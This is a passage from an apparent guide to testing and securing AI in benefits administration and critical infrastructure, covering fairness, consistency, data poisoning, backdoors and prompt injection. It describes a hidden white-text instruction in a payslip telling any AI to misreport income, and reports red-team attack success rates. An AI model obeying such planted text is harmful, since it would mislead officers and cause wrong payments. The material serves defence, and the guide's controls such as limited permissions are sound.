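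The critics objected to more than the results. The council that represents benefit recipients called the model disproportionate because only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality could leave a hard-to-detect bias against, for example, migrant women. He would prefer an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but haven't applied. The council member Elisabeth IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more personal contact with residents. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts argues for tackling the causes of discrimination instead of optimising a model afterwards, and suggests that preventing fraud may be better than detecting it.

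De Zwart's warning about combined groups applies to any fairness test. Ten characteristics with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, and most would contain too few people to measure. The agency has to work with tenants' groups to choose the combinations that matter most, and admit that it cannot test the rest.

### Testing language models for consistency

The agency's second model, which summarises files, needs additional tests because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of the time on 500 hard legal questions, asking each question 20 times with identical wording and settings that should have minimised randomness. Depending on the model, the answer about which party should win changed between runs on 10.6 to 50.4 per cent of the questions.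 The questions came from cases that had divided judges, and those models are now old.

Testers check consistency by running the same file several times and by changing details that should not affect the result, such as names or the order of documents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines both checks. It groups 544 questions that are easy for people into 136 families of four similar questions. It runs each question six times and calculates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, which requires 16 correct answers in a row.

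Requiring a model to be correct in all four of four runs is a demanding standard. A model that answers a question correctly in five of six runs has a single-try accuracy of 83 per cent. But only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four runs exclude the wrong answer, so the model scores 33 per cent on the stricter standard.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
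| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best of the 18 models averaged 85.8 per cent on the consistent measure, although each answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from answers that varied between runs. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer would therefore solve only part of the problem.

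These figures do not predict error rates in benefits work, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that at least one model had failed. Of the wrong answers, 73 per cent involved reading images, which is more of a concern for an agency that receives photographed payslips than for one that receives typed text. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistent score fell from 80.5 to 63.1 per cent when it used less reasoning effort, so an agency that switches to a cheaper setting after testing has to test again.

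A model can give consistent answers when a question is repeated but not when it is reworded. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that a model used to grade answers can become steadier across repeated runs while becoming more sensitive to wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 such models and found that rewording the question reduced agreement in almost every case, compared with repeating it.

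Overall accuracy can also stay almost the same while individual decisions change. In *SecJev* (2026), rewording 1,400 questions about computer security lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, but turned between 15 and 38 correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the model. A claimant whose result becomes wrong is not helped by another claimant's result becoming right. The agency should therefore compare the results for each file as well as the averages.

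Some models do well on such tests. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded clinical dilemmas for three leading models. The models departed from their usual decisions in under 9 per cent of trials, which was statistically no worse than the 3 per cent when the wording stayed the same. When the researchers reversed the ethical content of a case, the decisions changed much more often, as they should. The agency needs a similar control, because a model that wrote the same summary for every file would pass a test of consistency alone. For example, testers could add an employer's letter that explains a discrepancy and check that the summary mentions it.

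### Language models and benefits decisions

Real files are often incomplete, and an official must then ask for more evidence before deciding. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four AI systems could recognise such cases, using 250 questions about unemployment benefits in Colorado. The researchers removed essential facts from more than half of the questions, so that the right answer was to withhold a decision. Given the relevant law and official guidance, the systems answered 84 to 90 per cent of the complete cases correctly, but on average recognised only 15 per cent of the incomplete ones.

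| Model and method | Complete cases | Incomplete cases |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary instructions | 84% | 8% |
| GPT 5.2, ordinary instructions | 85% | 30% |
| GPT 5.2, told to withhold a decision if facts are missing | 68% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checklist method | 89% | 89% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68 per cent of the incomplete cases, although none contained a fact that disqualified the claimant. Telling GPT 5.2 to be careful made it withhold decisions even when it had everything it needed. In the checklist method, one instance of the model lists what the law requires, another looks for each item in the file, and a third reviews the result. The system decides only if no essential item is missing. The cases were artificial, and newer models have since appeared, but the test is easy to copy. The agency can remove a payslip from a file and check whether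 the summary reports that it is missing.

A tool also has to improve the work of the people who use it. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which eight Colorado officials drafted follow-up questions for old claims, sometimes with a language model and sometimes without. All eight found the tool useful. Blinded reviewers preferred the model's own drafts to the questions officials had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and the originals in 31 per cent. Many agencies would have bought the tool on these two findings, although neither measures whether officials wrote better questions with it.

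But the officials saved only four seconds per draft on average, which could easily be chance, and reviewers saw no overall difference in quality between drafts written with and without the tool. The unaided drafts were also better than the originals, perhaps because the officials had more time or knew that someone was watching. Comparing the AI-assisted drafts only with past work would have credited the AI with an improvement that came from the conditions of the trial. Two officials who said the tool often suggested new topics did write better questions with it, which is encouraging.

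Other tools have helped more. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomised trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, in which a chatbot that explains benefit rules improved caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40 per cent, with the largest gains in the hardest cases. Looking up a rule is a different task from deciding what to ask a claimant, so neither trial can replace a trial by the agency itself.

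Agreement with officials is an imperfect test of a model because officials also make mistakes. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared experts and language models on disability certificates and found inconsistency in both. The agency should have at least two officers judge each test file independently. If they disagree, the file has no agreed answer to mark the model against.

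### The test report

The senior official who decides on release needs a report that someone outside the project can check. It should contain:

- The exact version of each model, with its threshold, instructions and settings, and a list of changes that would require a new test.
- The source and dates of the test claims, their base rate, and who decided the correct answers. It should state whether those people had seen the model's output.
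- The confusion matrix for all claims and for each group in the impact assessment, as numbers of people as well as percentages, with margins of error. Groups too small to measure belong on the list too.
- The results at several thresholds, with the agreed cost of each kind of error.
- The main fairness measure, the reason for choosing it and proof that the agency chose it before seeing the results, together with the results on the other measures.
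- A comparison with the plain earnings rule and with officers working without the model, on the same claims.
- For the file summaries, the results of repeated runs, reworded files and files with missing evidence, including how often a summary left out something in the claimant's favour.
- The stopping conditions from the agency's written decision, next to the measured figures.

The assessors then use the report to re-rate the risks in the impact assessment. A false positive rate of 12 per cent for tenants with irregular earnings could rule out scoring that group, no matter how well the model performed on everyone else.

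## Protecting the system from manipulation

The benefits agency has tested its models on old claims, written by people who did not know that a model would assess them. Once the system is live, some people will tailor their claims to it. A fraud model that caught 90 per cent of known frauds in the test may catch a much smaller share of frauds designed to evade it.

### Drawing up a threat model

A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, what they could reach and what damage would follow. The agency's security officer can draw the path of a claim from the web form to the payment and ask who can read or change anything at each point. Many attackers need no hacking skills because they have ordinary access to part of the process, and some want another person's claim to fail.

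| Who gains | What they can reach | What they might do | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant who hides income | Claim form, uploaded documents | Adjust details to lower the score, or hide an instruction in a document | A wrong payment, usually on one claim |
| A landlord who wants tenants out | Tip-off form, letters about the tenancy | Send false reports or doctored letters | Honest households lose their rent money |
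| A fraud ring | Hundreds of claims over several years | Learn which claims pass, and influence the training data | Large losses, and a model that misses one type of fraud |
| A dishonest officer | Case findings, perhaps the logs | Clear a friend's claim and delete the trace | Wrong payments and false training data |
| A data thief | Staff accounts, the models, the logs | Copy incomes and addresses | Danger to some claimants, such as those hiding from a violent partner |
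| Someone who breaks into the software company | Model files and updates | Alter a model before delivery | Possibly every claim at once |

The officer then gives each row a control and a person responsible for it. The impact assessment already includes a proposal to remove the number of tip-offs from the fraud score, which would take away one of the landlord's ways to manipulate the system. The landlord could still use letters, because they go into the tenants' files and the summarising model reads them. Security staff also want full logs of what a model read and wrote, but those logs contain the same payslips as the case files and need the same protection.

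### Altered inputs and poisoned data

NIST maintains a widely used classification of attacks on AI and published a new draft on 9 November 2026, with comments open until 18 December. The draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to a NIST bulletin (2026), the main new feature is a focus on agents, which have their own index of attacks. The previous edition (Vassilev et al., 2025) had two paragraphs on the security of agents and described research on it as in its early stages.

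The simplest attack on a predictive model is to alter its input, which is called evasion. A small change can move a case across the decision threshold. Vassilev and colleagues cite altered images that made software mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. With a benefits claim, a false statement can be enough. Suppose an agency's threshold for flagging a claim is 70 and a fraudulent claim scores 74. If a long tenancy lowers the score by six points and nobody checks when the claimant moved in, the claimant can reduce the score to 68 by giving a false date.

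Testers can measure this weakness by changing each unchecked field on known frauds and counting how many then score below the threshold. If the model originally caught 900 of 1,000 frauds but missed 200 of those 900 after the changes, its detection rate against people who knew how to alter the form would be 70 per cent, not 90. The best defence is to verify the field or remove it. Developers can also train the model on altered examples, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that making a model resistant to attack may make it less accurate and less fair, so the agency would have to repeat its group tests. Random checks also help because changing a form cannot lower the chance of selection.

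Data poisoning manipulates a model through the cases it learns from. An attacker may want to make the model generally worse, cause a particular mistake, or plant a backdoor, which changes the model's output whenever a case contains a hidden trigger. The attacker may not need access to the agency's computers. For example, a fraud ring could submit honest claims that share an unusual detail. Officers would correctly clear them, and the next version of the model could learn to associate the detail with honesty. Later fraudulent claims with the same detail would then receive low fraud scores. A search for wrong labels wouldn't reveal the attack, because every label would be correct.

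The agency can make this harder by limiting how much any one address, employer or officer contributes to the training data. It should also run each new version on a fixed set of claims that officers have verified by hand, and look closely at any group whose scores have dropped. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires them to record where they obtained the data. The agency should also record where its own cases came from. Without that record, it could not tell which cases to remove and might have to discard the whole model.

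### Stolen data and compromised suppliers

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data. It often behaves slightly differently on cases it has learned from, so someone who can query it repeatedly may be able to infer whether a particular person was among them. For a fraud model, this alone is sensitive because it shows that the person once claimed rent support and perhaps that the agency investigated them. Other attacks reconstruct parts of the training records. A fraudster who collects enough of the model's answers can also train a private working copy without stealing the original.

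All of these attacks are harder if the attacker can query the model less often and gets less detail in reply. The fraud model should therefore have no public interface. Officers can see the reasons for a flag without seeing a score to three decimal places, and the software can limit how many claims one account opens in an hour. The agency shouldn't withhold the reasons on security grounds, since officers need them to check the file.

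With a language model, the easier target is often the data it can open. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which a hidden instruction makes an assistant send private data to an outside address. A summarising model that can search all 100,000 claims could leak any of them. Giving it only a single file and no internet connection limits what it could leak and leaves it no way to send data out.

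The supply chain includes the software company, the developer of the language model its product uses, and the many smaller programs that both use. An attacker who compromises any of these may reach every customer. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. The code changes if anyone alters the file, so a matching hash proves that the agency has the file the supplier released. That file may already have been compromised before its release, so ETSI also requires organisations to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. The agency should keep the last version that passed its own tests, ready to restore. The contract has to give it the right to carry out these checks and to keep and restore that version.

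### Prompt injection through claimants' documents

The agency's summarising model reads whatever claimants upload. Its developer combines instructions and documents into one text, and the model predicts what should come next from all of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection, which exploits this design, with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by passing form entries to the database separately from the commands. Language models don't separate instructions from data, so David C thinks that nobody may ever stop prompt injection entirely.

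*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) proves that no set of AI guardrails withstands every hostile prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. NIST (2026) presents the proof as a reason to monitor and update AI systems continually instead of securing them once. The proof does not show how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, which is the practical question for an agency.

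Suppose a claimant with two jobs uploads payslips from only one of them. One payslip contains a line of white text on a white background, which an officer would not see. It instructs any AI that reads the file to report that the income matches the tax record and to leave out the other employer. The agency has bought a filter that stops 95 per cent of such attempts, and 50 claimants try it in a year. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92.3 per cent.

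| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes in 50 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5 | 92.3% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 39.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. If all 50 claimants copied the same text from a website, the filter might stop every copy or none. The chance of any success could then be as low as 5 per cent, but if the text got through, the agency would face 50 successes at once. The expected number of successes is 2.5 whether or not the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table indicates.

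### What recent tests found

The security firm Gray Swan held a public competition in prompt injection with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In each of the 41 scenarios, an AI agent was doing an ordinary task, and the participant controlled one piece of text it would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, the participant had to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. A benefits officer whose summary omitted an employer would likewise have no sign that anything was missing.

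Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were still finding attacks that worked at the end. Even at a 0.5 per cent success rate, an attacker making 50 independent attempts would have a 22 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. However, participants knew which action to trigger and could see the conversation before writing their text. A claimant would know much less, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that get only one turn.

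Those models are now old. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic publishes detailed figures for its Claude models, and they show both clear progress and how much depends on the setting:

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
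| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, a 4.7 per cent success rate would rise to 38 per cent after ten tries and 99 per cent after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on Opus 4.5 also succeeded nine times as often in this test as in the competition, where many of the attempts came from beginners. A supplier who quotes one success rate should therefore say who the attackers were and how many attempts they had.

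VentureBeat's reported results for Opus 4.6 are the most useful for someone designing a system. The same model resisted every attack on a restricted coding task, but failed more often than not when it controlled a screen and the attacker had 200 attempts.

Opus 5 did better still in Anthropic's own software, where no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. At that rate, 50 independent attempts would have a 69 per cent chance of at least one success. The test also covered the model and Anthropic's software together, so an agency that connects the same model to its own programs would have to test that combination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports results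 similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but adds that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection of successful attacks may consist mostly of one trick in different words, so when a tester reports a thousand attacks, the agency should ask how many different methods they represent.

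### Why permissions matter more than the filter

A better filter reduces how often attacks succeed, while permissions determine what a successful attack can do. Suppose the average rent payment is €500 a month. If the summarising model could approve one month's payment on only the claim it is summarising, the expected 2.5 successes would cost €1,250. If it could change bank details on any claim, one success could redirect a month's payments on all 100,000 claims, or €50 million. Confining the model to one claim would therefore cut the largest possible loss from a single success to a hundred-thousandth, while replacing the 95 per cent filter with a 99 per cent one would cut the expected number of successes to a fifth.

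David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning an assistant with real authority whom an outsider can trick into misusing it. The article recommends a rule from the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to those of that person. A claimant may submit evidence but may not decide the claim, read other files or change the payment system, so a model that has just read the claimant's documents should have the same limits. Operators of water works and power grids separate their industrial networks from office systems for a similar reason.

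The agency could build the summarising system as follows:

1. Ordinary software opens one uploaded document at a time and passes it to the model, marked as data. The model has no internet connection, no memory of other claims and no other tools. Reading documents separately prevents a landlord's letter from affecting how the model reads the tenant's payslip.
2. The model fills in fixed fields, such as employer, period, amount and page number, or writes "not found". It has no field for a recommendation, a view of the claimant's honesty or a message to the officer.
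3. Ordinary software checks the fields. A date must be a date, and an amount must appear on the page that the model cites. If a check fails, the officer gets the document without a summary.
4. A separate program compares the claim form with the tax office's records, as in the plain earnings rule. The model's output never enters this comparison or the fraud score.
5. An officer reads the original documents and enters the decision in the payment system under a personal login. A second officer must approve any suspension or unusually large payment.

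In the hidden-text example, the instruction might still make the model misreport a payslip. But the second employer appears in the tax records, which the claimant cannot edit and the model never handles, so the officer would see the discrepancy anyway. The attack would be more dangerous if the missing income were cash that did not appear in the tax records. The officer would then depend on the documents themselves, whether or not the office used AI.

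Fixed fields also limit how far the summary can sway an officer's judgement, because a free-text summary could repeat an attacker's argument in the agency's own neutral style. However, they make the summary less helpful, and the officer still has to read the originals, so the system saves less time than its supplier may have promised. If the business case depends on nobody reading the documents, the agency should drop the summaries. David C gives the same advice for any system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

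The filter is still useful as an alarm, but an alarm does not prove fraud. If the filter wrongly flagged only 0.5 per cent of clean files, it would produce about 500 false alarms a year alongside 47 or 48 real ones. Hidden text can come from a payroll company's template or a scanner, and the claimant may not know about it. A flagged file should therefore go to an officer who reads it without the model's help, while payments continue. Failed checks and blocked actions are also worth reviewing, because attackers usually need several tries to refine an attack.

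### Using ETSI and ATLAS as checklists

ETSI, a European standards body, adopted its baseline in December 2025, and national standards organisations had until 30 September 2026 to publish it. Its 13 principles follow a system from design to disposal. The agency can turn them into a list of evidence that someone must be able to produce:

| Phase | Main requirements | Evidence at the agency |
|---|---|---|
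| Design | Model the threats, including AI-specific ones, and grant only the permissions a function needs | The threat table, and a list of everything each model can open or change |
| Development | List and protect all components, separate training from live systems, document data and test security | Inventory, hashes, sources of training cases and test results |
| Deployment | Tell users about limitations and how the system uses their data | Officers' guidance that explains hidden instructions |
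| Maintenance | Supply security updates, log activity and monitor behaviour | Logs, and a new security test after each major update |
| End of life | Delete data and models securely | Written confirmation from the agency and the supplier |

The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires organisations to keep logs, but only recommends that they analyse them, use independent security testers and be able to restore a known good version. The agency should make all three recommendations compulsory for itself, because keeping logs cannot stop an attack if nobody reads them.

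The standard is also weak on the people whom decisions concern. It recommends that organisations support users and "affected entities" after a security incident, but it defines affected entities as those "not directly affected" by the system or its decisions. Read literally, that definition excludes the claimants. The agency's incident plan should specify who will find the claimants whose cases an attacker may have altered, and who will restore any stopped payments.

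ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks from the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage, and links them to defences and real cases. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. It also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique, which separates attacks that have worked only in research from better-proven ones. The catalogue has grown quickly since. MITRE (2026) reports that one project alone helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, many of them for agents and language models, and that ATLAS is now released monthly.

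The security officer can go through ATLAS with the threat table and note for each technique whether anyone in the table could use it, how strong the evidence is and which control would stop it. Mapping a whole attack this way shows where one control would block several routes. MITRE (2026) used this method in a February investigation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without constant supervision, to find techniques that attackers relied on repeatedly. At the agency, most routes from an uploaded document to a wrong payment would need a model with power over payments, so removing that power would block those routes. But ATLAS describes attacks on AI in general. The landlord's false tip-offs require no knowledge of AI, and the officer might never have thought of them without talking to tenants.

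### Secrecy and auditors

Some details would help an attacker, including the exact threshold, the model files, the filter's rules and any weakness the agency has not yet fixed. Auditors need the same details to find out whether the system is safe and fair. ETSI's standard requires protection for confidential data and models, as well as an audit trail of how developers built and changed the system. Vassilev and colleagues accept that releasing less information can make attacks harder, but warn that it may also restrict beneficial uses.

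An agency can avoid much of the conflict between openness and security by letting auditors inspect the system without publishing its details. An auditor can work on the agency's premises with a read-only account that expires, and the agency can log what the auditor opens. Neither the threshold nor the model is published, which addresses the concern officials may have that publication helps cheats. The auditor must be free to choose the tests, including planting hidden instructions in sample documents, and to see both the successful and the failed attacks. Amsterdam went further towards openness by running journalists' own tests of Smart Check.

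Secrecy also needs limits, or an agency could call any embarrassing result a security matter. For each item it withholds, the agency should record what an attacker could do with it, who approved withholding it and when that approval expires. ETSI requires a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities, which gives outsiders a lawful way to tell the agency what they have found. An auditor might then delay publishing a weakness for 90 days while the supplier repairs it. Prompt injection cannot be fully repaired, so the agency should publish that the weakness exists and which actions the model cannot take.

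## Using AI in the control systems of critical infrastructure

At a water works, the output of an AI system can move machinery, so an operator may have only seconds to notice an error, while an officer at the benefits agency has days to notice a wrong flag. Operational technology (OT) is the term for computers that monitor or control physical processes. It includes the controls of pumps, dams, power stations and traffic lights, as well as fire alarms and the heating in an office block.

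The Purdue model, a common way of describing such a plant, arranges its computers in levels from the machinery up to the office network. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate and seven partner agencies give examples of AI at each level:

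| Level | Equipment | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, motors and valves | Their readings train predictive models or reveal unusual behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that run one machine or process | A small model detects a fault or keeps the process in a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Operators' screens and control software for one process | A model warns of early signs of equipment trouble |
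| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a site and store its readings | A model predicts when equipment needs maintenance, or recommends actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office computers of the site and the company | A language model improves a work process, and another model searches plant and office data for signs of an intruder |

Levels 0 to 3 mostly use predictive models. Language models usually work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes using data copied from the plant. A mistake at level 1 can move a valve, whereas a mistake at level 4 or 5 might produce a muddled work order, which a technician could question.

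### Why seconds matter

An AI system that closes a valve on a water main too quickly, for example to isolate a supposed leak, could burst the pipe, injure anyone working beside it and cut off a district's water. Flowing water has momentum, and stopping it suddenly raises the pressure by roughly the density of the water, times the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe, times the change in flow speed. For water moving at one metre per second in a typical metal main, the rise is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar, on top of the normal pressure of a few bar. In a main two kilometres long, any closure faster than four seconds causes the full rise, because a pressure wave takes that long to reach the far end and return.

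Protection against such physical harm is called functional safety. Cybersecurity protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and computer systems. A security failure can become a safety failure, as the makers of the Trisis malware intended when they targeted the systems that shut down a plant in an emergency. But a system can also be secure and unsafe, for instance if the software controlling a valve relies on readings from a broken sensor. Some security measures are dangerous in a plant. For example, locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office, but in a plant it could prevent an operator who mistypes a password from stopping a pump in an emergency.

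The AI Act's rights assessment and right to an explanation do not cover infrastructure systems, so people who use the water supply rely heavily on this engineering to protect them.

### The joint guidance as a procedure

The nine agencies' guidance is voluntary. A water company that wants AI to manage the pressure in its mains could apply it in this order:

1. Justify the use. The company checks whether an established method would do, such as a pressure sensor with a fixed limit, and whether its staff could maintain an AI system. NSA (2025), the American intelligence agency that helped to write the guidance, advises operators to add AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.
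2. Protect the plant's data. Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety logic remain useful to an attacker for years. Pressure readings normally lose their value quickly, but a model that learns from them may preserve information about them. The company needs to know where its supplier stores both kinds of data and who can open them, including from abroad.
3. Question the vendor. Some control devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. The company should ask where the model runs, which software components it contains, whether it works without the vendor's cloud, and whether the vendor will report signs that it can give bad advice. The company must be able to switch the AI features off itself.
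4. Test away from the live plant. Engineers start with simulations and then connect real controllers to a simulated water network, which they call testing with hardware in the loop. Such a test can reveal that a correct command arrives two seconds too late. Only after this should they try the system on the live plant.
5. Send data out without letting the AI in. The plant pushes its readings to a separate system, preferably over a one-way link. The AI has no standing connection back, so an attacker who takes it over cannot use it to reach the pumps.
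6. Set safe operating limits. The company defines a safe range for each device and checks the AI's output against independent sensors. For example, the controller could refuse to close the valve in less than 30 seconds, whatever the AI recommends. If the flow slows evenly, that would reduce the surge in the two-kilometre main from 10 bar to about 1.3.
7. Log the AI under its own identity. If it shares an operator's login, investigators cannot tell who closed the valve. The log should include the time, the inputs and the outputs.
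8. Prepare the fallback. The company decides in advance how far the AI's performance may fall before ordinary automation or manual control takes over. Operators also need regular practice, because people who never run the pumps by hand forget how.

With a one-way link, an AI system can advise operators but cannot control anything. If a company wants AI to move a valve, the model must either have a connection into the plant or run inside a controller. CISA and its partners recognise that some modern controllers run small models, but they advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. For most companies, it is better to start with advice alone, because the company can compare months of recommendations with its operators' actions before giving the AI control of anything.

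### Language models and safety decisions

The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT). Their main reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They also point to the randomness that developers usually build into language models.

Models have improved a great deal since December 2025, but the position still holds because the evidence safety engineers need is hard to produce. The international standard IEC 61508 grades a protective function by how rarely it fails when needed. At the third of its four levels, the function must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. To demonstrate this with 95 per cent confidence by testing alone, engineers would need to run about 3,000 realistic emergencies without a failure, and repeat the tests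 whenever the supplier changed the model. They don't have to rely on testing alone for a simple pressure switch, because it has few parts and they know how each of them fails.

A language model can determine a safety decision in practice even if it has no access to the controls. During an alarm, a tired operator might ask the office chatbot which valve to close and follow the answer. The company should therefore tell operators in its emergency procedures to use the plant's tested instructions, and it could set the chatbot to refuse such questions.

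Operators have few standards for judging other kinds of AI. CISA and its partners observe that current AI standards mostly suit office systems, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards of industrial plants. They also leave open whether tools that explain a model's reasoning are good enough for operational technology (OT).

NIST plans to fill part of this gap with a profile, a version of its risk management framework adapted to critical infrastructure. The concept note, *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 7 April 2026), lists the sector's strict requirements, including deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output) and graceful degradation (a system under strain loses functions gradually instead of all at once). The note's examples range from vehicles with fail-safe controllers to agents that respond to cyberattacks on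 their own.

NIST is more eager than the nine agencies for operators to adopt AI. Its *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* is intended to give operators more confidence to deploy AI agents. No draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and NIST is also revising the framework that the profile is meant to apply. An operator buying a system now cannot wait for the profile, but can write requirements for deterministic behaviour and fail-safe operation into the contract.

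### The generator example

The joint guidance describes a fictional organisation whose industrial generators break down too often and cost too much to maintain. The organisation considers an AI system that would predict failures 30 days in advance from sensor readings and maintenance records. Collecting the data must not push the network above 80 per cent of its capacity, and alarms must rarely be false and must come with enough context for staff to act on them.

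The organisation would count the project a success if downtime fell by 25 per cent, maintenance costs fell by 15 per cent and overall equipment effectiveness rose by 10 per cent. Equipment effectiveness usually means availability multiplied by speed and quality of output, each as a share of the ideal. The starting figures below are invented:

| Measure | Before | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Downtime per year | 400 hours | 300 hours |
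| Maintenance cost per year | €200,000 | €170,000 |
| Overall equipment effectiveness | 85% | 93.5% |

These targets are less consistent than they seem. Saving 100 hours would raise the generator's running time from 8,360 to 8,460 hours a year, or 1.2 per cent. Effectiveness would therefore rise only from 85 to 86 per cent, unless the generator also ran closer to full output. The reduction in downtime could account for the whole 10 per cent gain only if the generator had previously been out of service for about 29 per cent of the year. A company that copies the example should replace its percentages with targets based on its own records.

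The 30-day warning also needs checking. If a replacement bearing takes ten weeks to arrive, a month's warning lets the company plan a shutdown but not prevent one. The example mentions only the risk that staff might replace equipment too early, but a missed failure could be worse, particularly if the company has cut routine inspections because it trusts the predictions.

The example gives no number for "rare" false alarms. Suppose the model checks 20 generators once a day, two of them are heading for failure during the year, and it detects both. If 1 per cent of the checks on healthy generators raise an alarm, staff will receive about 72 false alarms and two real ones that year. Most of the alarms are false because the base rate of failure is low, which is also why most of the benefits agency's fraud flags were wrong.

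Each false alarm sends a technician to a healthy machine, and some lead to an unnecessary shutdown. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms also distract operators and add to their mental load, which can cause further mistakes. After dozens of wasted visits, staff may postpone a visit to a machine that is failing. The company should limit weekly alarms to the number its crew can properly investigate, and send doubtful cases to a weekly maintenance review instead of the control room.

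### Zero trust without locking out the operator

Zero trust is a security approach that grants no one access just for being inside a network. Defenders check each user and device, and plan as if an intruder had already got in. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (CISA, 2026), which several US agencies published in April, warns against copying the methods used on office networks into a plant. An ordinary security scan can knock an old controller offline, encryption can delay time-critical messages, and updates may require a shutdown that the operator can schedule only occasionally.

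The agencies recommend dividing the plant into zones that can keep running if they lose contact with the outside. Data should mostly flow outwards, and a device called a data diode can enforce this physically. Systems that control a process need to be separate from those that shut it down in an emergency. Otherwise, an AI model that could change both the water pressure and the pressure limit could bypass its own safeguard, whether through an error or an attack.

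Operators must have emergency accounts that bypass normal restrictions for a short time, with written procedures and close auditing. The AI should have no such account.

The response to an attack also depends on which part of the plant the intruder has reached. If someone has compromised the safety network, shutting down may be right, because it loses the operator money but avoids risking lives. If the problem is on a disconnected engineering computer, the plant may keep running. A water company should make these choices before an incident, since shutting down can cause harm when a hospital needs the water.

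### How far AI has come in grids and transport

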